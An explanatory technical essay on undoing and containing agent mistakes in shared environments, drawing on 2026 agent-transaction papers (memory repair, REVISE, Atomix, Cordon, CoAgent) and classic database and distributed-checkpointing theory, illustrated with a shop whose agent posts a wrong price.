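Asking an agent to decide again won't help if its memory still contains the mistake, such as a note that the product costs 60. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested a way of repairing an agent's memory and its answer together. Someone first has to identify the faulty memory. The method then works as follows:

1. It builds a dependency graph of the agent's memories, conclusions, plans, tool calls and answers, from records that the agent's software made at the time.
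2. It follows the links from the faulty memory to everything that may depend on it.
3. It keeps a conclusion or plan if that also has a source unaffected by the fault.
4. It deletes the faulty memory and sets aside memories derived from it that have no other support and still repeat the false detail.
5. It asks the model to redo the affected steps that could have influenced the final answer, and always to write a new answer.

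The test had 150 cases of shopping, travel booking and customer support. The researchers planted errors such as false or outdated memories, and checked whether each repair led to a correct answer. They then loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and asked the same question to see whether the failure came back. All the methods used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The last column below gives the share of all cases in which the answer was correct both times.

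| Method | Correct after repair | Failed again, among repaired cases | Average model calls | Correct both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 | 33% |
| Let a model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 | 68% |
| Repair guided by the graph | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 | 63% |
| Same, but redo nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 | 78% |

Of the methods in the table, the graph-guided one gave the most correct answers immediately, but more than a quarter of the failures returned. Letting a model decide what to repair gave more lasting results. Redoing nearly every step was better still, but it needed over four times as many model calls as the graph-guided method. Someone who only needs today's quote can use the graph-guided method. If Agent B will write quotes from the same memory for months, the extra calls are probably worthwhile.

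Most of the weakness came from outdated memories, for which 78.1% of the repaired failures returned. This may be partly because deleting a note that gives an old price doesn't necessarily store the current one.

Step 3 is also less strict than it sounds, because one unaffected source is enough, even if it supports only part of a plan. If Agent B planned to supply 10 units for 600, an unaffected stock count would support the 10, and the method could keep the 600 even though the count doesn't support that figure. When Wang and colleagues removed this step, correct answers rose from 85.3% to 88.0%, but the repair lost 1.4% of the sound memories. The test hardly used step 4's rule for derived memories. Of the 143 derived memories considered, 141 had other support, and none were set aside.

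The method did better in a second test of 50 tasks, most with several false memories. It gave a correct answer in 68.0% of cases, and only 5.9% of those failed again. The best alternative was correct in 54.0% of cases, and letting a model decide was correct in 26.0%. Wang and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences may not mean much. The faults were also artificial, and every method started with the faulty memories already identified. Finding them might be the hardest part in a real shop.

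### Keeping work that is still valid

Someone may notice the mistake while agents are still working on the results. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *REVISE*, studied a related case, in which a user changes the instructions halfway through a job. Their program, REVISE, divides the job into steps and records which pieces of information each step read. When one piece changes, REVISE follows the links from it and chooses what to do with each step:

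| State of the step | Affected by the change | Not affected |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | run it again | keep the result |
| Running | stop it, and run it again if still needed | let it continue |
| Not yet started | don't start it on the old information | start it as planned |

In the shop, the corrected price would count as such a change. REVISE would redo Agent B's quote and Agent C's forecast, keep Mira's description, and let an unrelated stock check finish. A simpler method goes back to the first affected step and redoes everything after it, but this would also repeat later work that was still sound.

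Another change may arrive while the repair is running, so REVISE checks each result again before making it final and holds back the effects of tool calls until then. If its records don't show what a step read, it redoes more of the job, up to a full restart. That happened in all 48 test cases without detailed records.

Across 15,939 runs, REVISE always reached the same result as a full restart with the latest information. Of these runs, 15,000 came from a test under heavy load, and 300 were difficult cases in which changes arrived at awkward moments. On LangGraph, a framework for building agents, REVISE made 56.0% fewer model calls than a full restart and 43.6% fewer than redoing everything after the first affected step.

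The savings in time and money can be much smaller than the reduction in calls. On another framework, LLMCompiler, calls fell by 40.6% compared with a full restart, but tokens, the units of text a model processes, fell by only 7.9%. On LangGraph, the typical job finished only 5.9% sooner than with the simpler method, even though the model ran for half as long. Many of the skipped steps would probably have run alongside slower ones that still had to finish.

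Real jobs don't always divide into independent parts either. Qi and colleagues examined 30 messages that users of coding agents sent while work was in progress, and classed 20 as real changes to the job. Of these, 6 seemed to leave a separate part of the work untouched, though the researchers could not tell from the logs whether those parts were independent. Another 10 were better suited to redoing everything after a certain point. The sample was too small and selective to give general rates, but it suggests that this simpler method would often be good enough.

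REVISE can recover with little extra work because it holds back effects until its final check. If someone notices Agent A's mistake the next day, the quote may already be with the customer. Redoing the step then produces a second quote, and REVISE would need a way to withdraw the first one. Wang and colleagues likewise let their memory repair rerun a tool with outside effects only if someone can reset or compensate for those effects. A recovery program should therefore block tools that send emails or take payments until a person has looked at the new result.

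When Agent B redoes the quote, it should start from the old one and change only what the price affects, so a delivery date Mira added by hand stays in place.

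## Keeping others from building on work that may be withdrawn

Agent B's quote went wrong because it could read the new price before anyone had checked it. Whoever sets up a shared environment decides, deliberately or not, when others may read an agent's changes and when they may overwrite them. If others have to wait until a change is final, a mistake caught before then can be fixed without repairing anyone else's work. But waiting delays their work, and an agent's task lasts much longer than an ordinary database transaction.

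Database researchers worked out the options for open transactions, those that have neither committed nor aborted. The same ideas fit an agent's task if somebody reviews it before it becomes final, with approval as the commit and rejection as the abort.

### Dirty reads and cascading aborts

A *dirty read* is a read of a value that another transaction has written but not yet committed. Suppose Agent A's price change is waiting for Mira's approval, but the database already shows 60. Agent B reads the 60 and drafts the quote. If Mira rejects the change, the price returns to 40, and the database has to abort Agent B's transaction too. If Agent C has already read the quote for its forecast, the database has to abort that transaction as well, in a chain called a *cascading abort*.

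The University of Washington lecture slide *Avoiding Cascading Aborts* recommends avoiding cascades because they need complex bookkeeping and can force any number of transactions to abort. The situation is worse if Agent B has already committed, because its quote is then guaranteed to be permanent. The database must either break that guarantee or keep a quote based on a rejected price.

### Recoverable, cascade-avoiding and strict schedules

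A *schedule* is the order in which a database runs the steps of several transactions. In the usual notation, w1[x] means that transaction T1 writes item x, r2[x] means that T2 reads it, c1 means that T1 commits, and a1 means that T1 aborts. Database theory has three increasingly strict standards for schedules:

- In a *recoverable* schedule, a transaction commits only after every transaction it read from has committed.
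- In a schedule that *avoids cascading aborts*, transactions read only committed values, apart from values they wrote themselves.
- In a *strict* schedule, no transaction reads or overwrites an item until every other transaction that wrote it earlier has committed or aborted.

| Schedule | Recoverable | Avoids cascading aborts | Strict | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1[x] r2[x] c2 a1 | no | no | no | T2 has committed work based on a withdrawn value |
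| w1[x] r2[x] a1 a2 | yes | no | no | T2 has to abort because T1 did |
| w1[x] w2[x] a1 c2 | yes | yes | no | undoing T1's write can erase T2's |
| w1[x] c1 w2[x] c2 | yes | yes | yes | T2 builds only on final work |

Each standard implies the weaker ones. A strict schedule never allows a dirty read, so it avoids cascading aborts. A schedule that avoids cascading aborts is also recoverable, because if T2 reads only committed values, every transaction it read from committed before T2 did. The middle two rows show that the weaker standards don't imply the stronger ones.

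A separate standard is serializability, which means that the result is the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. Lecture slides from TUM use the first schedule in the table to show that a test for serializability alone can accept an unrecoverable schedule. A strict schedule can also fail to be serializable:

r1[x] r2[x] w2[x] c2 w1[x] c1

Strictness protects people from work that someone may withdraw, but they can still act on old information. For example, an agent might read a stock of 100 and, after someone else's sale commits, set it to 120. The stock count then no longer reflects the sale, even though nobody read or overwrote uncommitted work.

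A database also can't detect that Mira typed 66 because she saw the unapproved 60 on her screen. Hiding all output until commit would prevent this, but an agent that needs Mira's opinion on the price has to show it to her before committing. It should at least label the price as a proposal.

### How an abort can erase someone else's write

Databases often abort a transaction by writing back the pre-images it saved. Suppose x is 1 and two transactions overwrite it without reading it:

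| Step | Value of x | Saved pre-image |
|---|---|---|
| T1 writes 2 | 2 | T1 saves 1 |
| T2 writes 3 | 3 | T2 saves 2 |
| T1 aborts and puts back its pre-image | 1 | |

T2's write is lost, although x would be 3 if T1 had never run. A full restore erased Mira's description in the same way. Banning dirty reads doesn't prevent this loss, because T2 never read x and the schedule therefore already avoids cascading aborts.

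Suppose x is 1, transaction T1 sets it to 2, and T2 then sets it to 3. If T1 aborts, restoring x to 1 would erase T2's write. A conditional restore would prevent this by changing x back only if it still held the 2 that T1 wrote. But if T2 then aborts as well, the database finds the 3 that T2 wrote and restores x to 2, its value before T2's write. x should be 1, because the 2 came from T1, which has already aborted.

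Strictness rules out both errors. T2 can't write x until T1 has ended, so T2's pre-image is always a final value. If T1 aborts, x returns to 1 before T2 saves that value and writes 3. Pre-images are therefore enough to undo any open transaction in a strict schedule. University of Washington's *Strictness (cont’d)* shows that a schedule stops being strict at w1[x] w2[x], even before either transaction aborts.

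### What waiting costs when the writer is an agent

Databases can enforce strictness with locks that each transaction holds until it ends. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that locks a database transaction would hold for milliseconds can last for minutes while a model generates its output. Agents also tend to read widely, for example by searching a whole folder, so they lock many items they never change.

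Lyu and colleagues built ten pairs of tasks bound to interfere with each other, some in simulated office software and some on a live computer cluster. They ran each pair ten times with each method. Without coordination, the two agents finished about 1.5 times as fast as they would have one after the other, but only 13% of the runs ended correctly. With locks, most runs ended correctly, but the agents were only 1.04 times as fast as they would have been one after the other. Locks also caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run, in which each agent waited for a lock that the other held and one had to start again.

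*Optimistic concurrency control* lets each transaction run without locks, then checks whether anything it read has changed. If so, the transaction starts over. This ran at 0.93 times the speed of running the agents one after the other, and it used 1.83 times as many tokens because the agents repeated so much work. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on agents that work at the same time, also concludes that locks block others for too long and restarts waste too much computation. It suggests studying ways to interrupt a model while it is working.

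The cost can be lower when agents collide less often. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) compared methods in 1,800 sessions with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Locking raised costs by at most 1.6 times with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude. A form of optimistic checking used about 8% more tokens on one workload and showed no clear difference on the others.

A person's review can take far longer than a model's thinking. If Agent A changes the price at 18:00 and Mira approves it at 9:00 the next day, an ordinary lock would stop everyone from quoting a price during those 15 hours. It is usually better to let people read the last approved price, 40, until the new one is approved. Many databases can do this by keeping several versions of an item. Readers then never see unapproved work, and only someone who wants to change the price has to wait.

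Updates to stock counts require less waiting, because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. Agent B can record a sale while a delivery of 20 is still unconfirmed, as long as the sale doesn't rely on those 20 units.

### Separate working copies

Programmers usually keep unfinished work apart by giving each agent its own copy of the project. A Git *worktree* is an extra working folder with its own branch, connected to the same history as the main folder. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) explains that agents in different worktrees can't see each other's uncommitted edits. Git can report conflicts when someone merges the branches, whereas in a shared folder one agent may silently overwrite another's work. If a reviewer rejects a branch, deleting it removes that agent's work without affecting anyone else's.

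Keeping the copies separate works better than telling agents to stay out of each other's way. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared the two on Commit0-Lite, a test of writing software libraries, and PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers:

| Arrangement | Commit0-Lite | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1% | 57.2% |
| Several agents in one folder, told to edit different files | 56.1% | 55.5% |
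| Several agents in separate worktrees | 59.1% | 63.3% |

On PaperBench, agents that shared a folder did worse than a single agent. Worktrees raised the score, but the team using them needed 168 steps on average, compared with 67 for the single agent.

The separation also has gaps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a Claude Code session in a worktree can't use its editing tools on the main folder, and shell commands are blocked unless the program can confirm they will stay out of it. But all the worktrees share one Git directory, and if a user approves a shell command in one worktree and chooses "don't ask again", the approval normally applies in the others too.

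Separate branches also do not protect a shared development database, test website or cloud account, as Hall (2026) points out in *AI agent collisions*. Agents on separate branches can still delete each other's test data. Hall recommends giving each agent its own database and login where possible. Otherwise, only one agent at a time should write to the shared resource, and everyone should be able to see which one it is.

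A clean merge, like a clean revert, can still produce a program that doesn't work. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes catching some of these problems earlier by having each agent declare what it plans to change and what it assumes will stay the same. A control program compares the declarations before it allows risky edits. This could stop one agent from renaming a function while another writes code that calls it, but only if both agents declare the function.

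Dirty reads happen again if one agent starts from another's unmerged branch. Suppose Agent A adds a delivery calculator on a branch, and Agent B builds a checkout page on that unreviewed branch. If Mira rejects the calculator, Agent B has to rebuild the checkout page, which is a cascading abort. Merging Agent B's branch only after Agent A's keeps the work recoverable. Starting every branch from the main one avoids the cascade, but Agent B then has to wait for the calculator.

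Working copies also go out of date. Lyu and colleagues describe a case on a live computer cluster in which one agent repaired three services that were running a faulty version of their software. A second agent was preparing a test release of one of them, using whatever version that service was running. It read the version before the repair and created the test release after the first agent had finished listing what to repair. Both agents reported success, but the test release still had the faulty version.

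Separate copies wouldn't have helped, because the two agents changed different things and their changes would have merged without a conflict. Many live systems can't be copied and merged anyway, so agents working in them need another way to keep their effects provisional.

### Holding effects back until commit

A program between the agent and its tools can hold an effect back until the whole task is ready. *Atomix*, by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, is

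 a program of this kind. It treats each tool's effects according to how easily someone could undo them:

- Reversible effects, such as database changes and refundable bookings, happen at once. Atomix compensates for them if the transaction aborts.
- Effects that can wait, such as some file changes, happen only at commit.
- Irreversible effects, such as emails and payments, also wait for commit. The agent gets a message that the action is in the queue.

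Each transaction has a number, called an epoch, that gives its place in the order. Atomix records everything the transaction reads or changes. When the agent has finished, the program that runs the agents *seals* the transaction, so it can't gain any more reads or effects. Each item also has a *frontier*, a marker that can move up to epoch e only after every earlier transaction that touches the item has committed or aborted. If R(T) is the set of items that transaction T read or changed, and e(T) is its latest epoch, T can commit only when

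frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every item r in R(T)

Suppose Agent A's price change has epoch 1, and Agent B's quote, including the email to the customer, has epoch 2:

1. Agent B reads the price, writes the quote and calls the email tool. Atomix holds the email.
2. Agent B finishes, and its transaction is sealed.
3. The frontier for the price can't reach 2 until Agent A's transaction has ended, so the email waits.
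4. Atomix checks whether the price has a newer committed version than the one Agent B read. If so, it aborts the quote and Agent B tries again. If not, it sends the email.

Mohammadi and colleagues say that this prevents dirty reads between transactions that go through Atomix. But in the published procedure, an item's version number rises only when a transaction commits. If Agent B reads the 60 and Agent A's transaction then aborts, the version number stays the same, so the check in step 4 would apparently pass and the customer would get the wrong quote. Raising the number after an abort as well would prevent this.

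The Atomix paper also acknowledges that anyone outside Atomix can see reversible effects before an abort. If Mira opens the product page directly, she sees the 60 as soon as Agent A writes it, and Atomix can't undo what she does next.

### How Atomix performed when agents competed

In one test, four agents worked on the same customer order, some trying to cancel it and others trying to change its address. Each agent read the order, paused as if planning, and then wrote its change. A violation was a committed change based on a version of the order that another agent had already altered. These are the averages over 100 runs, with waiting times from a second test in which the agents worked on different orders:

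| Method | Violations per run | Wait, same order | Wait, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 4.97 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| A lock for each tool call | 4.91 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| One lock for the whole workflow | 0 | 112 ms | 45 ms |
| Optimistic checking | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |

Locking each call separately hardly helped, because an agent released the lock after reading and then planned its change without one. Holding a single lock for the whole workflow prevented the violations but made agents wait even when they worked on different orders. With 64 agents, it made them wait an average of 2.4 seconds per task.

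Optimistic checking avoided waiting by rejecting 3,000 outdated changes over the 100 runs. The results list no rejections for Atomix, but Atomix also aborts and retries transactions that have read outdated values. The difference in repeated work may therefore be smaller than it looks.

The waits were short because the planning pauses were short. In another test, which also included faults, GPT-4o-mini did the planning and each call took about 700 ms. Agents then waited 1,651 ms per run with a workflow lock and 635 ms with Atomix. Atomix can also stall if an agent hangs, because the frontier can't pass an unfinished transaction. A change that waits overnight for Mira's approval would likewise hold up later transactions on the same item.

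Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 cases in which a transaction failed and its email should not have been sent. Atomix, which holds back irreversible effects, sent none of these emails, while a saga, which only compensates afterwards, sent 400. Both delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching test.

These results depend on correct descriptions of the tools. When the researchers deliberately described tools as touching fewer items than they did, 66 violations occurred in 200 trials. Labelling irreversible tools wrongly let through 17 emails or similar effects in another 200 trials. Describing a tool too broadly caused no errors, only more waiting, so a developer who is unsure should choose the broader description.

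Atomix also doesn't check whether a change is correct. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid changes, and none once the researchers added a content check. If nobody checks the price before commit, Atomix will make Agent A's mistake final, even though it commits changes in the right order.

### Cordon's shadow copy and outbox

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction, so that a check can cover everything the agent did. It puts file changes into *shadow state*, a private version of the files. The agent sees its own changes when it rereads a file, but nobody else does. Emails, messages and other external actions go into an *outbox*.

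Cordon also records *lineage*, which links each result to the earlier results it came from. Suppose an agent reads a log that contains a password, summarises the log, and puts the summary in a message to colleagues. Each step looks harmless by itself, but the lineage connects the message to the password, so Cordon can stop the message before it is sent. The same links could show that a quote was based on an unapproved price.

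At the end of the task, Cordon checks the file changes, the outbox, the lineage and the agent's permissions together. If they pass, it copies the changes into the real files and releases the external actions. If they fail, it discards both. Cordon cannot recall a message that has already gone out, so it keeps a record for whoever has to deal with the consequences.

Chen and colleagues tested rollback on only five scripted sequences of actions, with 15 trials in all. Each trial ran a faulty step, rolled it back and checked whether the task could continue:

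| Method | Median rollback time | Median leftover differences | Task could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| `git restore` | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| `git reset` | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| `git reset` and `git clean` | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git methods left untracked files behind. Adding `git clean` removed most of these, but it didn't restore changed file permissions in one of the five sequences. The comparison shows that discarding a private copy can be quicker and more complete than cleaning up a real folder. It is too small to show how often Cordon would fail in practice, and it didn't measure whether another person's later edits survived.

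A shadow copy can go out of date, just as a branch can. If Mira edits the returns page while an agent is rewriting its shadow copy, replacing her page at commit would erase her edit. A system that uses shadow copies should check whether the real file has changed since the agent copied it and, if so, merge the two versions. Cordon also can't observe the changes some tools make, so it blocks those tools or records that they fall outside its protection.

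### Letting others see the work early

Sometimes an agent can't continue without a real result, such as a booking number or evidence of whether a repair to a live service worked. The change then has to take effect at once, and the system needs a plan for everyone who uses the change before it is final.

A saga lets others use an agent's changes before they are final, but by itself it repairs only the agent's own changes, not the work of others who read them. The system can also track who read what and abort their work too. This avoids waiting, but one withdrawal can set off a cascade of aborts. Khan tested a system of this kind with three models, in sessions where a supervising agent could retract a plan that others were using. It prevented the retracted plan from corrupting later work in all 120 sessions with a retraction. The retraction rate depended on the supervisor's model, with one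 never retracting a plan and another doing so in 44.5% of sessions. Letting others use changes early wastes much less work when withdrawals are rare.

CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' system, has the affected agent repair its work instead of restarting it. With the faulty test release, it notified the second agent that the service's version had changed. The agent decided that only the version in its test release was wrong, and corrected it with one command. It finished the repair 6.4 seconds after the change. Both tasks finished in 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when run one after the other and 63.7 seconds with optimistic checking.

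Notifying everyone about every change can cause an endless loop of corrections. If one agent must set x to half of y and another must set y to half of x, each change makes the other agent's result out of date. CoAgent prevents this by ranking the agents at the start and sending notifications only from earlier agents to later ones. It can also undo writes that happen in the wrong order and reapply them in the right one, so each reversible tool must save the information needed to undo its change before it runs. Emails and payments wait until all earlier agents have committed.

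Over the ten pairs of tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In 5 of 100 runs, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. That is a good result for tasks designed to clash, but such an error leaves a wrong value that looks final. People outside the system get no notification.

### Choosing an arrangement for each item

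| Arrangement | Who sees unfinished work | How to withdraw it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate working copies | the agent and its reviewers | delete the copy | outdated assumptions, clean merges that don't work, clashes in shared databases and accounts |
| Effects held until commit | nobody, for the effects that can wait | discard them | tools that bypass the system, wrong labels, mistakes that pass the review |
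| Early visibility with compensation | everyone | compensate, then repair or abort dependent work | sent emails, and anything people did after seeing the change |

One environment can use all of these methods. In the shop, agents could edit the website on separate branches, and customer emails could wait in an outbox. A new price could stay a proposal until Mira approves it, while everyone keeps quoting the current price of 40.

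Deliveries are harder, because the shop wants to know about them early. Agent A could record the 20 units as expected stock, in a separate column that everyone can see. The units would become available for sale only when someone at the shelf confirms they have arrived. Agent B could still sell 5 of the 100 units actually in stock, and cancelling the false delivery would leave the correct count, 95.

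## Returning several agents to a consistent point

When agents share results, returning one of them to an earlier state can leave the others with results it has no record of producing. Suppose Agent A saves its state at 10:00, raises a price to 60, tells Agent B, and then returns to its 10:00 state. Agent B still has the new price, but Agent A has no record of it. Agent B could also return to an earlier state, but this may undo something it had told Agent A, which would then have to go back further. Even if both agents have saved many states, it is possible that none of Agent A's is consistent with any of Agent B's.

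This problem also arises in systems where several processes exchange messages and have to recover when one crashes. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) compares the solutions. In this field, a checkpoint is the saved state of one process, so a snapshot of the whole system needs a checkpoint from each process.

### Orphan messages

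An *orphan message*, such as Agent A's message about the price, is one that the receiver still has after the sender has rolled back to a point before sending it. A *consistent global checkpoint* is a set of checkpoints, one for each process, with no orphan messages between them.

The reverse case, a message sent but not yet received, is consistent because the message could still be on its way. But the system has to save such messages and deliver them again after a rollback, or they will be lost.

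*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) illustrates both errors with two processes that pass a single token back and forth. If a snapshot records the sender just before it passes the token and the rest of the system just afterwards, it contains two tokens. If it records the channel before the token enters and the processes while the token is in transit, it contains none. If the token were a refund that one agent hands to another, restoring the first snapshot could pay the customer twice, and restoring the second would leave the customer unpaid.

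### How two agents fall back to the start

Suppose agent P writes code and agent Q reviews it. They start from saved states p0 and q0, and each takes further checkpoints whenever it suits its own work:

1. Q sends m1.
2. P receives m1, takes checkpoint p1 and sends m2.
3. Q receives m2, takes checkpoint q1 and sends m3.
4. P receives m3, takes checkpoint p2 and sends m4.
5. Q receives m4, and then P fails.

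P returns to p2, its latest checkpoint, and the rollback spreads from there:

| Rollback | P is at | Q is at | Orphan message |
|---|---|---|---|
| P returns to p2, before it sent m4 | p2 | its present state | m4 |
| Q returns to q1, before it received m4 | p2 | q1 | m3, which Q sent after q1 |
| P returns to p1, before it received m3 | p1 | q1 | m2, which P sent after p1 |
| Q returns to q0, before it received m2 | p1 | q0 | m1, which Q sent after q0 |
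| P returns to p0, before it received m1 | p0 | q0 | none |

Both agents are back at the start, and the three checkpoints they took did not help. This is called the *domino effect*, a term that Elnozahy and colleagues trace to a 1975 paper by Randell.

A cascading abort removes work that relied on something withdrawn, but the domino effect can also remove work that had nothing wrong with it. For example, m3 had no fault, and P loses the work it did with m3 only because Q has no checkpoint between sending m3 and receiving m4. If Q had one there, P could have stayed at p2, and the agents would have lost only m4 and whatever followed it.

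### Finding a useless checkpoint

A checkpoint is useless if it can't be part of any consistent global checkpoint. Netzer and Xu (1995), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for consistent global snapshots*, proved exactly when this happens, using what they call a *zigzag path*. A zigzag path from one checkpoint to another is a sequence of messages that meets three conditions:

- A process sends the first message after taking the first checkpoint.
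- Whichever process receives a message sends the next one, either in the same interval between checkpoints or in a later one.
- The last message arrives before its receiver takes the second checkpoint.

The middle condition allows a process to send the next message before it receives the previous one, as long as it takes no checkpoint in between. The path can therefore go backwards in time, unlike an ordinary chain of cause and effect. A checkpoint is useless if and only if a zigzag path leads from it back to itself.

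In the example, Q sends m1 and later receives m2, both between q0 and q1. P receives m1 before p1 and sends m2 after p1. The path m2, m1 therefore starts and ends at p1, so p1 is useless. Neither of Q's checkpoints is consistent with p1, since m1 is an orphan if Q is at q0, and m2 is an orphan if Q is at q1.

In the same way, m3 and m2 make q1 useless, and m4 and m3 make p2 useless. But p2 was usable until Q received m4, because until then it was consistent with Q's current state. An agent can't tell from its own checkpoint whether that checkpoint will still be usable an hour later. A system that logs who sent what to whom can work out the latest consistent set of checkpoints, called the *recovery line*, and warn people when it has fallen far behind the present.

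### Coordinated checkpoints

The simplest way to avoid the domino effect is to have all the processes save their states together. A coordinator pauses the processes, waits until they have received every message still in transit, and has them save before they continue. The drawback is that every process must wait for the slowest one.

Chandy and Lamport's method doesn't stop anyone. They compare it to several photographers taking pictures of a sky full of migrating birds, which they then have to piece together. A special message called a *marker* shows where the pictures join:

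1. One process records its state and sends a marker to each process it can send messages to, before sending them anything else.
2. A process that receives its first marker records its own state, if it hasn't already, and sends markers in the same way.
3. If a process had already recorded its state when a marker arrives, it also saves the messages that reached it on that channel between the recording and the marker. These were on their way.

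No orphans can occur, because any message P sends after recording its state arrives behind P's marker, and Q has recorded its own state by then. This works only if messages arrive reliably and in order. The combined record always shows a state that could have occurred, though the system may never have been in it.

Koo and Toueg's *Checkpointing and Rollback-Recovery for Distributed Systems* (1987) describes a method that reduces the number of processes that have to take part in each checkpoint. As Elnozahy and colleagues explain it, the process that starts a checkpoint contacts those it has communicated with since the last one, they contact others in turn, and only this group saves its state. If Agent C has been working alone, it can ignore a checkpoint by Agents A and B. However, a process that has saved its state can't send messages until the whole group has finished.

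### Checkpoints forced by messages

Processes can also take checkpoints on their own schedules, provided they take extra ones whenever a message might make an existing checkpoint useless. One simple rule is that a process takes a checkpoint before receiving a message if it has sent any messages since its last checkpoint.

In the example, Q would save before receiving m2 and m4, and P would save before receiving m3. When P fails and returns to p2, Q returns to the extra checkpoint it took just before m4, and the rollback ends there. This requires three checkpoints beyond the three that the agents chose to take. Elnozahy and colleagues cite experiments in which processes always took at least twice as many forced checkpoints as voluntary ones, and they report that the approach works poorly with many processes.

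### Message logging

*Message logging* can recover states between checkpoints. It assumes that a process always behaves the same way except when something unpredictable happens, such as a message arriving. The system logs each of these events. After a crash, it restores the latest checkpoint and replays the events in their original order. In the example, P would restart from p2 and send exactly the same m4 again, so m4 would not be an orphan and Q could carry on.

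There are three versions, which differ in when they store the log:

- *Pessimistic* logging stores each event before it can affect another process. This slows down normal work but keeps recovery simple.
- *Optimistic* logging stores events a little later. A crash can lose the latest ones, and other processes may then have to roll back too.
- *Causal* logging attaches events that aren't yet in permanent storage to outgoing messages, so that the receivers have copies. Normal work stays fast, but recovery is complicated.

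According to Elnozahy and colleagues, every commercial system with message logging used the pessimistic version. Pessimistic logging should also suit agents, since storing a log entry usually takes far less time than calling a language model.

An agent's log has to include every response from the model, because the same context can produce a different response next time. Replaying the whole log would also repeat the agent's mistake. If m4 was wrong, P should replay its log only until just before it sent m4, and Q should restore q1 and replay until just before m4 arrived. The system has to discard the second copy of m3 that Q sends during its replay. Both agents then keep all their work from before the mistake, whereas using checkpoints alone would have returned them to the start.

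Elnozahy and colleagues compare the methods on these points, among others:

| Method | Domino effect | Checkpoints kept by each process | Furthest rollback | What output requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checkpoints | possible | several | the start | not possible |
| Coordinated checkpoints | no | one | last joint checkpoint | all processes coordinate |
| Forced checkpoints | no | several | possibly several checkpoints | all processes coordinate |
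| Pessimistic logging | no | one | last checkpoint | the sender decides alone |
| Optimistic logging | no | several | possibly several checkpoints | several processes coordinate |
| Causal logging | no | one | last checkpoint | the sender decides alone |

Researchers have judged coordinated checkpoints better overall than separate ones, because coordination takes very little time compared with saving the states. However, one checkpoint per process is enough only for recovering from a crash, which people notice immediately. A team may not discover an agent's mistake until a week later, so it has to keep older checkpoints and logs too.

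### Output that nobody can recall

The last column of the table concerns messages that leave the system. Elnozahy and colleagues point out that a printer can't unprint a character and a cash machine can't take back money it has paid out. They treat the outside world as one more process, which never fails and can't roll back.

Before sending anything to the outside world, the system has to make sure it can recover the state it is sending from. This is the *output commit* problem. With coordinated checkpoints, the agents have to take a joint checkpoint before every email, which causes long delays. Pessimistic logging is more practical for agents that write to customers all day, since each agent can send an email as soon as its own log is safely stored.

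This protects the customer from a crash but not from a mistake. If the email contained the wrong price, the shop wants to return to a point before the email was sent, which makes the email an orphan message. Unlike an agent, the customer can't be returned to a point before they received it.

### Messages through files and databases

The theory assumes that processes communicate only by sending messages, but agents also communicate through everything they share. When Agent B reads a price that Agent A wrote, the effect is the same as if Agent A had sent it. If a rollback removes the price from the database but not from Agent B's context, Agent B is left with an orphan.

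*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) divides the state of a group of agents into three parts: each agent's context and local files, the plan and task list of the orchestrator (the program that assigns the work), and external systems such as databases. A consistent checkpoint has to include all three. If the shop restored its agents and its database but not the task list, the list might still show the quote as finished, and no agent would write it again.

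Checkpoints in agent systems may leave out much of the system's state. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes checkpoints that save only selected processes and omit messages still in transit. Restoring them generally doesn't restore mailboxes, databases or payment systems either. The survey *Always-On Agents* found few rollback mechanisms, and they do quite different things. Some revert a stored fact, some compensate for a half-finished task, and the fewest undo an outside effect.

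An orchestrator can also spread one agent's mistake to the whole team. *Token Coherence* (2026) reports that frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI put the full text of a changed document into the next prompt of every agent that might need it. If the change was wrong and is rolled back, its text remains as an orphan in each of those agents' contexts.

One solution is to number the checkpoints, a method that Elnozahy and colleagues describe for messages. Adapted to shared files and records, it could work like this:

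1. Each agent has a checkpoint number, and its tools attach this number to everything it writes.
2. Before an agent reads something with a higher number than its own, the software around the agent saves its context and raises its number to match.
3. To return to checkpoint 7, the team restores each agent's checkpoint 7 and undoes every write numbered 7 or higher.

When every agent returns to checkpoint 7, there are no orphans, because no agent had read anything written after another agent's checkpoint 7. If an agent skipped checkpoint 7, the team uses that agent's first checkpoint with a higher number. An agent that never reached 7 can stay as it is. The database also has to save a pre-image for each write.

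The numbering doesn't cover people, though. If Mira reads the wrong price of 60 and types in 66, her entry isn't numbered, so an agent could read it without saving its context first. Step 3 makes the agents consistent with each other, but it would also undo good work by every agent. Somebody would still have to recover the work worth keeping by selective undo or by replaying it.

### Contexts that still contain undone changes

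An agent's context can bring back a mistake that someone has removed from the database, as uncorrected beliefs did in He and Yu's simulation. If Agent B still has the price of 60 in its context, it may use that price in the next quote or even "correct" the database back to 60. Deleting the tool result that contained the 60 may not be enough, because Agent B may have repeated the figure in text it wrote later.

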